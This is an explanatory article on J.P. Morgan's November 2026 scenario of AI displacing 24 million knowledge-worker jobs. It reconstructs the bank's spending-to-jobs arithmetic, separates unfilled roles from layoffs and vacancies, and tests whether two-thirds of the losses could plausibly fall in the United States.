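# Unfilled roles and the US share of losses in JP Morgan's November 2026 AI jobs scenario

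## What JP Morgan said in November 2026

In November 2026, J.P. Morgan gave its investment clients an illustrative scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) displaces about 24 million knowledge-worker jobs worldwide over five years. Knowledge workers, such as analysts, programmers, lawyers and administrators, mainly handle information. The bank thought much of the change could come from employers leaving roles unfilled rather than from layoffs. It added that about 16 million of the jobs would be American if two-thirds of the losses fell in the United States. Both numbers rest on assumptions the bank chose for illustration, and some press coverage overlooked this.

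Employers that shrink by leaving roles unfilled don't announce cuts. The people worst affected may be applicants who never learn that a job would have existed, which makes the claim hard to check and easy to misunderstand.

### The publication and its readers

The claim reached the public through a 27 November story by the Indian news agency ANI. Several sites ran the story, including webindia123, as *AI may put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk globally* (2026), and Deccan Chronicle, as *AI May Threaten 24 Million Global Jobs In Five Years* (2026). ANI attributed the figures to a report by J.P. Morgan Wealth Management, the arm of the bank that advises individual investors, but did not give the report's title.

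The passage appears to come from "The Price of Progress", the bank's annual outlook for investors for 2027. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Inflation, a fragmented world and the next phase of AI* (2026), dated 16 November, describes that outlook as newly released. The outlook's content also fits, because on J.P. Morgan Private Bank's web page for *The Price of Progress*, the bank's strategists add up what businesses, consumers and governments might spend on AI in the early 2030s, and they count business spending "inclusive of potential labor displacement". ANI describes a calculation that also starts from potential business spending on AI and assigns half of it to replacing jobs. But neither the web page nor the 16 November article contains the 24 million figure, so ANI's report is the main record of what the bank wrote about jobs. A second account from the same day, Open Magazine's *AI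 Could Put 24 Million Jobs at Risk in Five Years* (2026), gives the same figures and key quotation, though it may not be independent of ANI's copy.

The Private Bank's Global Investment Strategy Group, a team of economists and market strategists, writes the Outlook each year. The Wealth Management name in ANI's report is consistent with this reading, since the chief executive of J.P. Morgan Wealth Management signed the foreword to the previous edition, *Outlook 2026*. The readers are people with money to invest, some of them very wealthy. One of the Outlook's main points about inflation is that the prices of luxury goods and services the bank's clients buy have risen by more than 6% a year.

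Such readers have a particular reason to care about jobs. Technology companies are spending heavily on data centers, and customers must eventually pay for what those data centers produce. J.P. Morgan Private Bank estimates that the AI industry needs about $3 trillion a year in revenue by the early 2030s just to break even, and that about $3.5 trillion is plausible. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management puts these figures at $2.9 trillion and $3.6 trillion. Some of that money could come from what businesses would otherwise have paid in wages, and the jobs scenario estimates how many jobs that could involve. The bank also sees a risk to investors that job disruption and public opposition could slow the spread of AI and the growth of its revenue.

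The bank describes its AI spending figures in a footnote as illustrative, dependent on their assumptions and "not a forecast". The jobs figure seems to follow from those spending figures, and if so, the same caution applies to it. The bank adds in its legal notice that readers should not regard the material as a research report, and that other parts of J.P. Morgan may hold different views. The mid-year edition in the same series, J.P. Morgan's *Promise and Pressure* (2026), has a similar notice. It would therefore be wrong to cite the 24 million as a finding of J.P. Morgan's research department, since it is closer to a worked example that strategists prepared for clients.

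### The figures and their conditions

The worldwide total of 24 million jobs equals about 1.3% of the world's knowledge workforce in each of the five years, according to webindia123's copy of the ANI report. The estimate assumes that half of businesses' potential AI spending goes towards replacing jobs they would otherwise have filled, and that AI costs about half as much as the workers it replaces. The US figure of 16 million jobs is roughly 3 million a year, or about 2% of US payroll jobs. The bank compared that pace with the manufacturing losses of the 2000s and the Great Recession.

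One misreading of these figures is to take the 24 million as a prediction. The Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy, in *ఏఐతో ఐదేళ్లలో 2.4 కోట్ల ఉద్యోగాలకు ఎసరు!* (2026), gave its page the English title "AI May Eliminate 24 Million Jobs Worldwide in Five Years Warns JPMorgan". "May" is fair, but "warns" presents a what-if calculation as the bank's expectation, and "eliminate" suggests that 24 million people now in work will lose their jobs. The bank thinks AI is more likely to disrupt work within jobs than to eliminate roles completely, because it can so far do only part of what most jobs involve and will spread slowly.

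The rest of the Outlook also suggests that the bank did not expect the job losses in the scenario. In the bank's webcast for clients, Stephen Parker, its co-head of global investment strategy, expected the US economy to grow by 1.5% to 2% in 2027. When the host asked what could go wrong, his colleague Sitara Sundar named a sharp slowdown in spending on data centers, a failure of businesses to take up AI fast enough, and weak growth combined with stubborn inflation, but not mass job displacement. J.P. Morgan Wealth Management based its view of inflation on "slower wage growth and a stable labor market". These opinions mostly concern a single year and the scenario covers five, so they don't contradict it. But if the bank had expected US employers to shed 2% of payrolls every year, it would probably have put that near the top of its list of risks.

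The other mistake is to drop the "if" from the American figure. ANI reported that if two-thirds of the displaced roles were in the United States, about 16 million workers there would be affected. A few days later, bdnews24.com's *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026) kept the condition on the worldwide total but gave the 16 million as "about two-thirds of the total", as though the bank had worked out where the losses would fall. Open Magazine made clear that the American number holds only under a scenario in which two-thirds of the impact falls there. Neither ANI's report nor Open Magazine's includes a derivation of the fraction. Assuming one-third instead would halve the American figures without changing the worldwide total.

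Confusingly, ANI also uses the same fraction for an unrelated quantity. It reports that two-thirds of tasks may be theoretically exposed to AI, meaning that AI could in principle do them or speed them up. That figure describes tasks and doesn't indicate how many of the 24 million jobs are American.

### A team of ten

ANI quotes JP Morgan as saying that "much of the AI adjustment" could take the form of "roles left unfilled rather than layoffs". That claim depends on distinctions that people blur in everyday speech.

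Suppose an insurer employs ten people to handle claims, and one of them, Anna, leaves for a job elsewhere, leaving nine. Her departure is *attrition*, which covers staff who quit, retire or die, but not those the employer dismisses. If the insurer advertises her post, it has a *vacancy*, or job opening, until a successor starts.

Now suppose the insurer has bought an AI system that drafts letters and summarizes files. The manager gives Anna's routine work to the system, divides the rest among the nine people who remain, and never advertises her job. Her post is now an *unfilled role*, meaning one that the employer would have filled without AI but chooses not to fill. AI has displaced one job, where *displacement* means that AI does work that a person did, or would have been hired to do, whatever then happens to that person. Anna has lost nothing, since she left by choice and has a new job,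 so any loss falls on the person who would have replaced her.

In a *layoff*, Anna wants to stay, and the insurer dismisses her because the system can do her work. The payroll again ends at nine and AI has again displaced one job, but this time Anna is out of work and knows why.

Another case is the hardest to see. The insurer's business is growing and it had planned to hire an eleventh claims handler, but it drops the plan once the AI system is in place. Nobody leaves and the payroll stays at ten, yet employment is one job below the *baseline*, the employment that would have existed without AI.

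| What happens in the team | People on the payroll afterwards | Vacancy? | Layoff? | Jobs displaced by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna quits and the insurer hires a successor | 10 | Yes, until the successor starts | No | 0 |
| Anna quits and AI takes over her work | 9 | No | No | 1 |
| The insurer dismisses Anna and AI takes over her work | 9 | No | Yes | 1 |
| The insurer drops a planned eleventh post because of AI | 10 | No | No | 1 |
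| AI changes everyone's tasks and all ten stay | 10 | No | No | 0 |

An unfilled role in JP Morgan's sense is not a job opening. US surveys count an opening only where the employer is actively trying to fill the post, and the insurer in the example is not trying. If many employers behaved like the insurer, the number of job openings would tend to fall. The term is easy to misread because, in ordinary speech, an unfilled position is one the employer is struggling to fill, and a large number of them is good news for job seekers.

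ANI's wording mixes the cases. The agency refers to AI replacing tasks that employees currently perform, then to jobs that employers "would otherwise have filled", and then to 16 million American "workers affected". Only the second phrase fits every row of the table in which AI displaces a job. When an employer drops a planned post, there is no current employee to replace, and the person affected may not know it. ANI also doesn't report how much of the 24 million the bank meant by "much".

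The bank considers the outcome in the last row of the table more likely, but it is not fully separate from the others. Suppose AI lets each of the ten claims handlers do the same work in nine-tenths of the time. No job has disappeared, but nine people can now do the work of ten, so when Anna resigns the manager has a reason not to replace her. Change within jobs can therefore lead to an unfilled role later. Whether it does will depend on how the insurer uses the time saved. It could equally take on more claims or handle the existing ones with more care.

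### How the bank came to the claim

J.P. Morgan's strategists had been writing about AI and work for more than a year before the scenario appeared, and at first they focused on tasks. Fortune reported in *AI will spark ‘violent task churn’* (2025) that in September 2025 Jacob Manoukian, the Private Bank's head of US investment strategy, expected a period of "violent task churn" followed by broad productivity growth. In task churn, some tasks become obsolete while others appear, so the work changes faster than the number of people doing it. Manoukian thought humans kept lasting advantages over AI, including common sense, dexterity and the ability to answer for high-stakes decisions. He also saw AI making up for a shrinking working-age population.

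In its own article on the subject, J.P. Morgan Private Bank was fairly confident that institutions could limit the harm from AI job losses. It advised employers to give "no-joy" tasks to AI and retrain existing staff for new roles, and it suggested that governments encourage apprenticeships. It also thought that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had plenty of room to cut interest rates if AI left more people out of work. That room looked smaller by November 2026, when inflation was above target and the bank's strategists expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates twice more.

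Layoffs entered the discussion in early 2026, and the bank mostly doubted them. In a market commentary that February, Chase, the group's consumer bank, called a single moment of mass layoffs unlikely because it would require very fast adoption, settled regulation, and enough energy and computing infrastructure all at once. In another note, J.P. Morgan Private Bank expected the effect on the labor market to be less concentrated than some people suggested. According to ANI, JP Morgan said in November that the bigger risk would arise if the displaced jobs were concentrated in particular occupations or regions.

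J.P. Morgan Wealth Management's *Is AI taking jobs?* (19 August 2026) is the clearest forerunner of the idea of roles left unfilled. The bank's editorial staff found no sign that AI was causing job losses across the economy. They wrote that the most visible near-term effects looked like slower hiring and redesigned roles, especially in desk jobs with a lot of routine communication. They suspected that new graduates might be most affected, since AI speeds up the drafting, note-taking and basic research that junior staff learn from, but they cautioned that interest rates and the aftermath of the pandemic could be producing the same pattern.

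The November scenario counts the insurer's dropped eleventh post as a displaced job, which does not quite match the definitions in the August article. That article defines "job loss" as a net fall in employment or a broad jump in unemployment, and "task displacement" as AI changing how people do a job that still exists. The dropped post fits neither definition and belongs under what the article calls a hiring slowdown, which can happen while existing headcount stays steady.

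In August 2026, JP Morgan said that anyone looking for a single number for AI job loss might find the data disappointing. In November, its strategists gave one, based on assumptions about how much businesses will spend on AI rather than a count of jobs already missing.

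## How the 24 million figure is built

To reach 24 million, J.P. Morgan's strategists started with the revenue that the AI industry needs, estimated how much businesses might spend, and converted part of that sum into jobs. They do not appear to have reached the figure by assessing which occupations AI could take over. An older J.P. Morgan analysis on Chase's website, with data to the end of 2023, instead adapted work by the International Monetary Fund to quantify job displacement.

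According to J.P. Morgan Private Bank's 2025 article *Jobs in the AI revolution*, venture capitalists looked at 71 million American knowledge workers earning $85,000 on average and saw a $6 trillion opportunity. The bank added that "the total addressable market for AI is human labor", meaning that AI companies can hope to capture money now spent on wages. On that view, a forecast of AI sales also implies some payroll cuts.

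### What the AI industry has to earn

The strategists first estimated the yearly revenue that each gigawatt of data center capacity would need to pay its running costs, recover the price of the equipment over its useful life (five years for AI chips) and cover the cost of capital. This gives a break-even figure of $2.9 trillion to $3 trillion a year for the capacity that J.P. Morgan Wealth Management expects the world to have at the end of 2029.

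The plausible revenue of $3.5 trillion to $3.6 trillion is the bank's total for businesses, consumers and governments. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *Three forces. One global competition for capital*, the web page that introduces the Outlook, compares $3.5 trillion with about 9% of the wages of the world's knowledge workers, or about 20% of the revenues of S&P 500 companies. Revenue of that size would make AI a bigger industry than cars or oil.

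Only the business part of this total enters the jobs scenario. ANI's report gave no dollar figure for that part, but later press accounts did. *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years*, which relies on the Indian broadcaster NDTV, puts business spending at $2.4 trillion a year, of which $1.2 trillion replaces labor. The Gujarati news site Akila News (2026) gives the same two amounts. Both accounts are second-hand and may share an origin.

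If these amounts are right, the industry's finances depend heavily on replacing workers. Without the $1.2 trillion, plausible revenue would fall to $2.3 or $2.4 trillion, which is $500 billion to $700 billion short of break-even. With all other spending unchanged, AI would have to displace 10 to 14 million jobs for the industry to cover its costs.

But investors' need for this revenue does not show that employers will pay it. The technology companies are building first and looking for customers as they go. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at close to $800 billion in 2026, about five times the 2023 level. J.P. Morgan Asset Management also reports that this spending takes essentially all the cash their operations bring in, up from roughly 60% in 2025. In June, investors were divided over how long returns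 would take to catch up with the investment (Fortune, 2026). In the Outlook webcast, Sitara Sundar said that much of the business use of AI was still in "a handful of players".

The $2.4 trillion is best read as the revenue needed from customers to justify building the data centers, an amount the bank finds plausible. Someone who thinks the data centers are a bubble should expect less revenue and, by the same arithmetic, fewer displaced jobs.

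### From spending to jobs

ANI and Open Magazine reported the scenario's two main assumptions, and these are enough to reconstruct the formula:

jobs displaced = (replacement share × business spending on AI) ÷ (cost ratio × average pay)

The *replacement share* is the fraction of business AI spending that pays for work people would otherwise have done. The *cost ratio* is the cost of having AI do a job, divided by the pay of the person it replaces. The bank sets both at one-half.

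If each of the insurer's ten claims handlers costs $100,000 a year, AI that does one handler's work costs half that, $50,000. Only half of the insurer's AI budget goes towards replacing people, so it spends another $50,000 on AI for other work, such as helping the remaining staff catch fraud. The insurer therefore spends $100,000 on AI for each job displaced, the same amount the handler cost.

This is why the two halves cancel, leaving business spending divided by average pay. Worldwide, businesses would therefore spend as much on AI as they saved in wages, so employers as a group would gain only if the half of the spending that doesn't replace anyone brought in extra output or revenue.

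The other published figures provide a check on the reconstruction. Losing 24 million jobs over five years means losing 4.8 million a year. ANI's report equates that with 1.3% of the knowledge workforce, so the bank must be counting about 370 million knowledge workers worldwide. If $3.5 trillion is 9% of their wages, they earn about $39 trillion in total, or $105,000 each. The 2025 article gives a lower average, $85,000, for American knowledge workers. Displacing 24 million jobs at $85,000 to $105,000 each takes $2.0 trillion to $2.5 trillion of business spending. The $2.4 trillion reported in the press falls inside that range and corresponds to average pay of exactly $100,000.

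The figures fit together well enough that the formula is probably close to what the strategists did. The pay figure is odd, though, because an average of $100,000 for knowledge workers worldwide is higher than the bank's own figure for those in the United States.

Wage growth between 2025 and the early 2030s may explain some of the difference, and employment costs beyond salary may explain some too. *Job destroyer?*, an April 2026 analysis from J.P. Morgan Private Bank, estimates that a white-collar worker on $75,000 a year costs about $50 an hour, which comes to $104,000 over a full-time year of 2,080 hours. Neither explanation would make the average knowledge worker in India or Brazil as expensive as one in Chicago. The scenario makes more sense if the displaced jobs are mostly well-paid ones in rich countries, which a large US share of the losses would also require.

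### Changing the assumptions

The table starts from business spending of $2.4 trillion and average pay of $100,000, and changes one or two inputs at a time.

| Case | Replacement share | Cost ratio | Business AI spending | Average pay | Jobs displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's scenario | 1/2 | 1/2 | $2.4 trillion | $100,000 | 24 million |
| Less spending goes to replacing workers | 1/4 | 1/2 | $2.4 trillion | $100,000 | 12 million |
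| AI is cheaper | 1/2 | 1/4 | $2.4 trillion | $100,000 | 48 million |
| AI is dearer | 1/2 | 3/4 | $2.4 trillion | $100,000 | 16 million |
| Businesses spend half as much | 1/2 | 1/2 | $1.2 trillion | $100,000 | 12 million |
| AI replaces lower-paid workers | 1/2 | 1/2 | $2.4 trillion | $50,000 | 48 million |
| Less replacement and cheaper AI | 1/4 | 1/4 | $2.4 trillion | $100,000 | 24 million |

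Each of these rows is defensible, yet the largest total is four times the smallest. The last row has the same total as the first, although it describes a world in which businesses mostly buy AI to help their staff.

The evidence on the replacement share is weak. The bank's 2025 article cited research on how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About 60% of work-related queries involved *augmentation*, where AI helps a person with a task, rather than *automation*, where it does the task for them. Using the remaining 40% as the replacement share would give a total of about 19 million. But the research measured queries rather than spending, and automating a task does not necessarily displace a job. People's use of AI has also changed a good deal since then, as models have become able to work alone for much longer.

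The cost ratio is even harder to estimate. It has to include computing, software, the work of connecting AI to a company's records, and the staff who check its output. These costs will vary widely between a call center and a law firm. The ratio of one-half looks like a round number chosen to keep the illustration simple.

Average pay matters as much as the other inputs but has had the least attention. *Workforce in motion*, a study from the consultancy McKinsey by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), builds its estimate from occupations. It finds that more than 70% of the declining employment in the United States could be in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. The study covers automation in general, including jobs that J.P. Morgan would not count as knowledge work. Still, if AI mostly replaced office clerks on $50,000, the bank's $1.2 trillion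 would correspond to twice as many displaced people.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the amount of work stays the same, so if AI takes over a tenth of claims handling, a tenth of claims-handling jobs disappear. In practice, customers may buy more of a service when it becomes cheaper. The bank's 2025 article gives the example of cash machines, which helped cut the number of tellers in an average American bank branch from 20 to 13. Because branches became cheaper to run, banks opened many more, and employment rose overall.

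The same could happen in law. The bank's April analysis cites estimates that 92% of the legal needs of low-income households go unmet and that 40% of small businesses with a legal problem can't afford an attorney. If AI made legal help much cheaper, law firms might do far more work with the same number of people. The extra demand may not exist for other kinds of work. For example, few people would file more insurance claims because insurers could process them more cheaply.

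The formula also ignores jobs that AI creates. Ramírez and colleagues include these, and find that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. They still expect about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (a range of 6 million to 16 million) to need a new kind of job. The top of that range happens to match J.P. Morgan's illustrative US figure, but McKinsey's figure is the number of people who would have to change occupation, over a period twice as long. J.P. Morgan's 24 million is also a gross figure, so total employment would fall by less if displaced workers and disappointed applicants found work elsewhere.

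The formula also simplifies timing. It gives the total number of displaced jobs that spending of $2.4 trillion a year would support in the early 2030s, but not how quickly the world would reach that total. The bank divides the total by five to get its figure of 1.3% a year.

New technologies seldom spread this evenly. If the number of newly displaced jobs doubled each year instead, the same 24 million would include fewer than 800,000 jobs in the first year and more than 12 million in the fifth, about 3.4% of the knowledge workforce. That last year would be far harder on workers than the average suggests. Someone checking the scenario after two years would find only a tenth of the total and might wrongly conclude that it had failed.

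Falling AI prices could increase job losses or reduce the AI industry's revenue. Suppose the cost of replacing a $100,000 worker drops from $50,000 to $25,000. If businesses still spend $1.2 trillion to replace labor, they displace 48 million jobs, as in the table. If they only want to replace the original 24 million, their spending falls to $600 billion. The AI industry would then lose the other $600 billion in revenue, which is about the margin between the bank's plausible total and break-even, and that would be bad for the people who financed the data centers.

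The price of computing does not fall smoothly either. Federal Reserve (2026) gives prices for the leading AI chips, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's B300, released in August 2025, cost about 16% more per unit of computing than the B200, released six months earlier. Google's TPU v7, released that November, cost about a third as much per unit as the B300. Chip prices also only partly determine what a business pays, because better software can get more work out of the same chip.

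### Whether there would be enough chips

In April 2026, the bank had taken the opposite approach, asking how many workers the world's computing capacity could replace. Jacob Manoukian and Justin Biemann wrote the analysis, according to the Miami Herald's *J.P. Morgan examines if AI is really after your paycheck*. They were responding to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could raise US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. They used 10 million displaced workers as their test case.

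If one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, could do an hour of human work in an hour, replacing 10 million people would take only 2.4 million GPUs. This is presumably because a GPU can run all 168 hours of the week and a person works about 40, so each GPU does the work of roughly four people.

The strategists thought chips were far less capable than that, and they used prices to estimate the gap. The worker in their example costs $50 an hour, while a GPU rents for about $2.50, a ratio of 20 to 1. They inferred that a chip takes about 20 hours to do what a person does in one. On that basis, replacing 10 million workers would take nearly 50 million GPUs.

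They compared this with the likely supply of chips. Epoch AI expected the largest US data centers to hold the equivalent of a little over 25 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip, by the end of 2028. If chip sales kept growing exponentially, the big cloud companies and AI labs would own the equivalent of nearly 75 million. That would be enough only if nobody used any of these chips to train new models or serve consumers. If a third of the chips were available to replace workers, each would have to do an hour of human work in 3.5 to 10 hours, depending on how fast the number of chips grew.

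The weak step is the 20-to-1 ratio. If a chip rented for $2.50 an hour could do $50 of work in that time, employers would compete for chips and drive the rent up, so the low rent is some evidence that chips can't yet do it. But employers may also be slow to reorganize or wary of legal liability, and the bank itself thinks such institutional resistance slows adoption more than the models' limits do. The price gap doesn't measure how much each contributes to the delay. Rents also depend on how many chips manufacturers supply, and a single GPU can handle requests from many users at once, so an hour of GPU time isn't closely comparable to an hour of a person's work.

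The April figures allow a rough check on the November scenario. If AI costs half as much as a $50-an-hour worker, an hour of its work costs $25, enough to rent ten GPU-hours. Replacing 24 million workers at that rate would take about 58 million GPUs running around the clock. If such work used a third of all chips, there would have to be more than 170 million chips in total.

That is well beyond either projection for 2028, though the scenario runs to the early 2030s and covers the whole world. Construction could hold it back. In April the bank reported waits of three to five years to connect a data center to the grid, and order backlogs of six to seven years for equipment to generate power on site. But more efficient models would need fewer chips for the same work. A shortage of computing might well delay the 24 million, but the estimate is too rough to rule that figure out. The estimate also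 isn't a fully independent check, since the November revenue figures already assume that companies finish the capacity planned through 2029.

### Why the bank expects less

The bank expects a milder outcome mainly because, in its words, "every job is ultimately a collection of tasks", and AI can so far automate or assist with only some of them. An accountant, for example, has to sign and certify the results as well as prepare them. The April analysis gives the example of C.H. Robinson, an American logistics company. Its AI agents now produce in 30 seconds a price quote that used to take a person 15 minutes, but its headcount has fallen by only around 10% a year since 2022.

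In April the bank supported this argument with measurements from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's latest model, could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time and tasks of about two hours 80% of the time.

Such limits can change quickly. The bank says the 12-hour figure was more than double what Anthropic's models could manage in December 2025. A reliability problem measured in early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in 2031.

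The bank's point about knowledge work may remain valid longer. Instructions at work are often vague or incomplete, and employees rely on experience and a feel for people to decide, for example, whether to apologize to a customer, solve the problem themselves or escalate it. The bank described AI models' record at this kind of reasoning as mixed. If that remains true, AI may do large parts of many jobs but still need someone to decide what is worth doing and whether the result is good enough.

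That is a strong argument against AI eliminating whole occupations soon, but a much weaker one against the 24 million figure, because the formula doesn't require AI to do anyone's entire job. The total is about 6.5% of the 370 million knowledge workers. Suppose AI saved each of them 6.5% of their working time, a little over two and a half hours in a 40-hour week, and employers used all of the saving to run smaller teams. The world would have 24 million fewer knowledge jobs, and every remaining worker would still do tasks that AI cannot. As with the insurer's claims handlers, the outcome depends on how employers use the time saved.

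The bank's other reason is that most of the possible use of AI has not happened yet. Only 6% of US work hours are AI-assisted, according to the report in webindia123, while two-thirds of tasks may be exposed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of hours and the second a share of tasks. Exposure also includes tasks that AI could only speed up, so two-thirds is not a forecast of how much work will disappear. Still, 6% is low. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, the total saving would be 1.5% of working time.

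J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects productivity to depend more on how fast businesses close this gap than on any further leap in what AI can do. The April analysis gives reasons to expect businesses to be slow. Companies typically take 18 to 36 months to move even ordinary business software from pilot to full use, and many will hesitate to automate decisions until they know who is liable for mistakes. In *Why AI might strain the economy before it booms*, from early 2026, J.P. Morgan Private Bank expects finance, law and technology to feel the effects sooner than education and health care.

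Slow adoption is probably the best of the bank's reasons, but it delays displacement more than it prevents it. A company that starts a pilot in early 2027 and takes 18 to 36 months to reach full-scale use would get there between mid-2028 and early 2030, still within the five years. The same delay would also hold back AI revenue, which would be a different problem for the bank's clients. Businesses that adopt AI too slowly to displace many workers may also adopt it too slowly to spend $2.4 trillion a year on it.

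## What it takes for two-thirds of the losses to fall in the United States

J.P. Morgan makes the strong assumption that two-thirds of the job losses fall in the United States. By the bank's own head counts, American knowledge workers would have to lose jobs at about eight times the rate of those elsewhere. The measure that best fits two-thirds is the American share of one AI company's sales, but that share reflects where customers buy AI, which can be very different from where jobs are lost.

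### The American share of knowledge work

The 71 million American knowledge workers in J.P. Morgan Private Bank's 2025 article are about 19% of the 370 million that the November scenario implies worldwide. They earn about 15% of the pay, or $6 trillion out of $39 trillion.

If AI displaced knowledge workers at the same rate everywhere, the United States would lose about 4.6 million jobs over the five years. If two-thirds of the losses fell there, it would lose 16 million of its 71 million knowledge-work jobs, or about 22%. The rest of the world would lose 8 million of 299 million, or under 3%.

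The two head counts probably use different definitions. The US count equals about 44% of US payroll jobs, so it must include many ordinary office jobs. The worldwide count may include only a well-paid minority of workers, which would help explain why average pay is higher in that count than in the US one.

Using the same definition of knowledge workers for both the US and worldwide counts would probably make a two-thirds US share of losses even harder to reach. If a stricter definition left only 50 million knowledge workers in the United States, they would have to lose jobs at nearly 13 times the rate elsewhere. If a looser definition raised the worldwide count to 700 million, the multiple would be nearly 18.

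The table keeps the original counts and changes only the US share. It assumes 160 million payroll jobs, the number implied by the bank's figure of 2% a year.

| US share of the 24 million | US jobs over five years | US jobs a year | Percentage of US payrolls a year | US rate of loss compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 4.6 million | 0.9 million | 0.6% | The same |
| One-third | 8 million | 1.6 million | 1.0% | 2 times |
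| One-half | 12 million | 2.4 million | 1.5% | 4 times |
| Two-thirds | 16 million | 3.2 million | 2.0% | 8 times |

The bank's historical comparisons depend on the last row. According to webindia123's copy of the ANI report, losing 2% of payrolls a year would be more than four times the pace of manufacturing job losses in the 2000s and close to the pace of the Great Recession, but would last five years instead of two. That puts the manufacturing losses at a little under 0.5% of payrolls a year. If the US share were 19%, the AI losses would be only slightly faster than that and much slower than those of the Great Recession.

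### Pay in rich countries

The best argument for a high American share is that AI companies charge roughly the same for their models around the world, while the pay of the people those models might replace varies greatly between countries.

In the insurer example, AI does a $100,000 claims handler's work for $50,000 a year. Suppose an insurer in Manila pays $15,000 for the same work. AI would cost more than three times as much, so the insurer would have no reason to switch. If AI's price is the same everywhere, the bank's cost ratio of one-half holds only for well-paid workers, and most displacement would happen in countries with many of them.

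But there are many other rich countries, and the bank's 2025 article cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that over 60% of jobs across the developed world are exposed to AI. Americans make up a little under a third of the population of the advanced economies. Suppose they are a third of those economies' knowledge workers, and that poorer countries lose no jobs. The US share of losses would then be one-third if all the rich countries lost jobs at the same rate, and one-half if Americans lost jobs at twice the rate of people in the other rich countries. For the share to reach two-thirds, Americans would have to lose jobs at four times the rate, or more if poorer countries lost jobs too, for example in India's call centers.

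A share between one-third and one-half is easier to defend than two-thirds. It would mean 8 million to 12 million American jobs lost over five years, or 1% to 1.5% of payrolls a year.

The pay argument also weakens as AI gets cheaper. If the cost of doing a claims handler's job with AI fell from $50,000 to $10,000, the Manila insurer would save money by switching too. The American share of losses might therefore be high in the first years of the scenario and lower by the end.

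### Where businesses buy AI

Two-thirds is about the US share of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing puts the share from outside the United States at about a third. Less than 20% of the revenue came from subscriptions, so much of the rest probably came from businesses paying for what they used, which is the kind of spending the bank's formula requires.

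The bank may not have had this figure in mind. ANI and Open Magazine report no reason for the two-thirds share, and the strategists may have picked a round number that fitted a general impression that the US dominates AI. The Outlook refers readers to an appendix for the full method behind its revenue estimates, which might also explain the share.

Anthropic's sales are also weak evidence about the 2030s. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, after growing roughly twelvefold in a year, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which cites Reuters. That is about 0.2% of the $2.4 trillion that businesses would spend on AI in the bank's scenario. Most of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time, so the geographic split of its sales could change quickly. Chinese businesses mostly buy Chinese models, and including their spending would lower the American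 share.

Revenue from American customers can include payments for AI used in other countries. 龙 reports that two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue. If both are American software companies that build Anthropic's models into their own products, nearly a quarter of its revenue could count as American even if the people using those products work abroad. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms handled 47% of sales, up from 11% in 2023, though some of these sales may be to the same two customers. An American multinational can use one cloud account to pay for AI that its staff use in thirty countries.

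A lasting two-thirds share is also in some tension with the bank's case for AI revenue. J.P. Morgan Private Bank tells investors that to expect revenue of $3.5 trillion, they need to believe AI will be as ubiquitous as cars or oil by the 2030s. No country accounts for anything like two-thirds of the market for either, so if AI spreads that widely, the American share of spending will probably fall.

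If it didn't fall, American employers would pay two-thirds of the $2.4 trillion, or $1.6 trillion a year. That is about $22,500 for every American knowledge worker, more than a quarter of their average pay. Businesses elsewhere would spend about $2,700 per knowledge worker. At the $100,000 average wage used to rebuild the estimate, the wages saved on 16 million displaced jobs would roughly cover the American bill, but only once all those jobs had gone.

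The United States might account for two-thirds of the spending but less than two-thirds of the job losses, because if the cost ratio is one-half everywhere, each dollar displaces more people where pay is lower. If the displaced workers outside the United States earned $50,000 instead of $100,000, the $400 billion that businesses there spent on replacing people would displace 16 million, as many as in the United States. The worldwide total would rise to 32 million and the American share would fall to one-half. American businesses would have to do 80% of the spending to bring that share back to two-thirds.

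This calculation counts against the argument from pay, which assumed that AI has one price worldwide. The truth is probably between the two, because computing costs about the same everywhere but the people who install AI systems and check their output earn local wages.

### Data centers, adoption and dismissal rules

The location of AI computing capacity is a poor guide to where jobs will disappear. The United States has a great deal of that capacity, and the Miami Herald reports Epoch AI's count of 24 frontier data centers running, under construction or planned in the country. One of them, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should draw up to 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, more than Los Angeles uses on average. But its chips could process claims for an insurer in Munich as easily as for one in Milwaukee.

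Adoption matters more, since employers can't replace workers with AI they don't use. In the ANI report, AI assists 6% of American work hours. For adoption alone to explain an eightfold difference in job losses, the share in other countries would have to be below 1%. Alternatively, AI could come to assist about half of all work hours in the United States while other countries reached only 6%.

There is little sign of such a gap. Companies in rich countries such as Denmark and Singapore also use AI heavily. For India, *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* cites a survey by KPMG and the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business association, in which 93% of business leaders planned to deploy AI agents alongside staff and 59% already automated workflows.

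Surveys of this kind tend to overstate adoption. Companies may not carry out their plans, and an automated workflow could be anything from sorting an inbox to a whole department's work. Still, if 59% is even roughly right, the share of businesses automating work in the United States can't be twice as high, let alone eight times. A large difference would have to come from how much work each American company hands over to AI.

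Most American employers can also dismiss people at short notice and without giving a reason. In much of Europe, an employer needs a valid reason, has to consult staff representatives before large cuts, and often owes compensation. If AI displaced people mainly through layoffs, this difference would be a good reason to expect faster losses in the United States.

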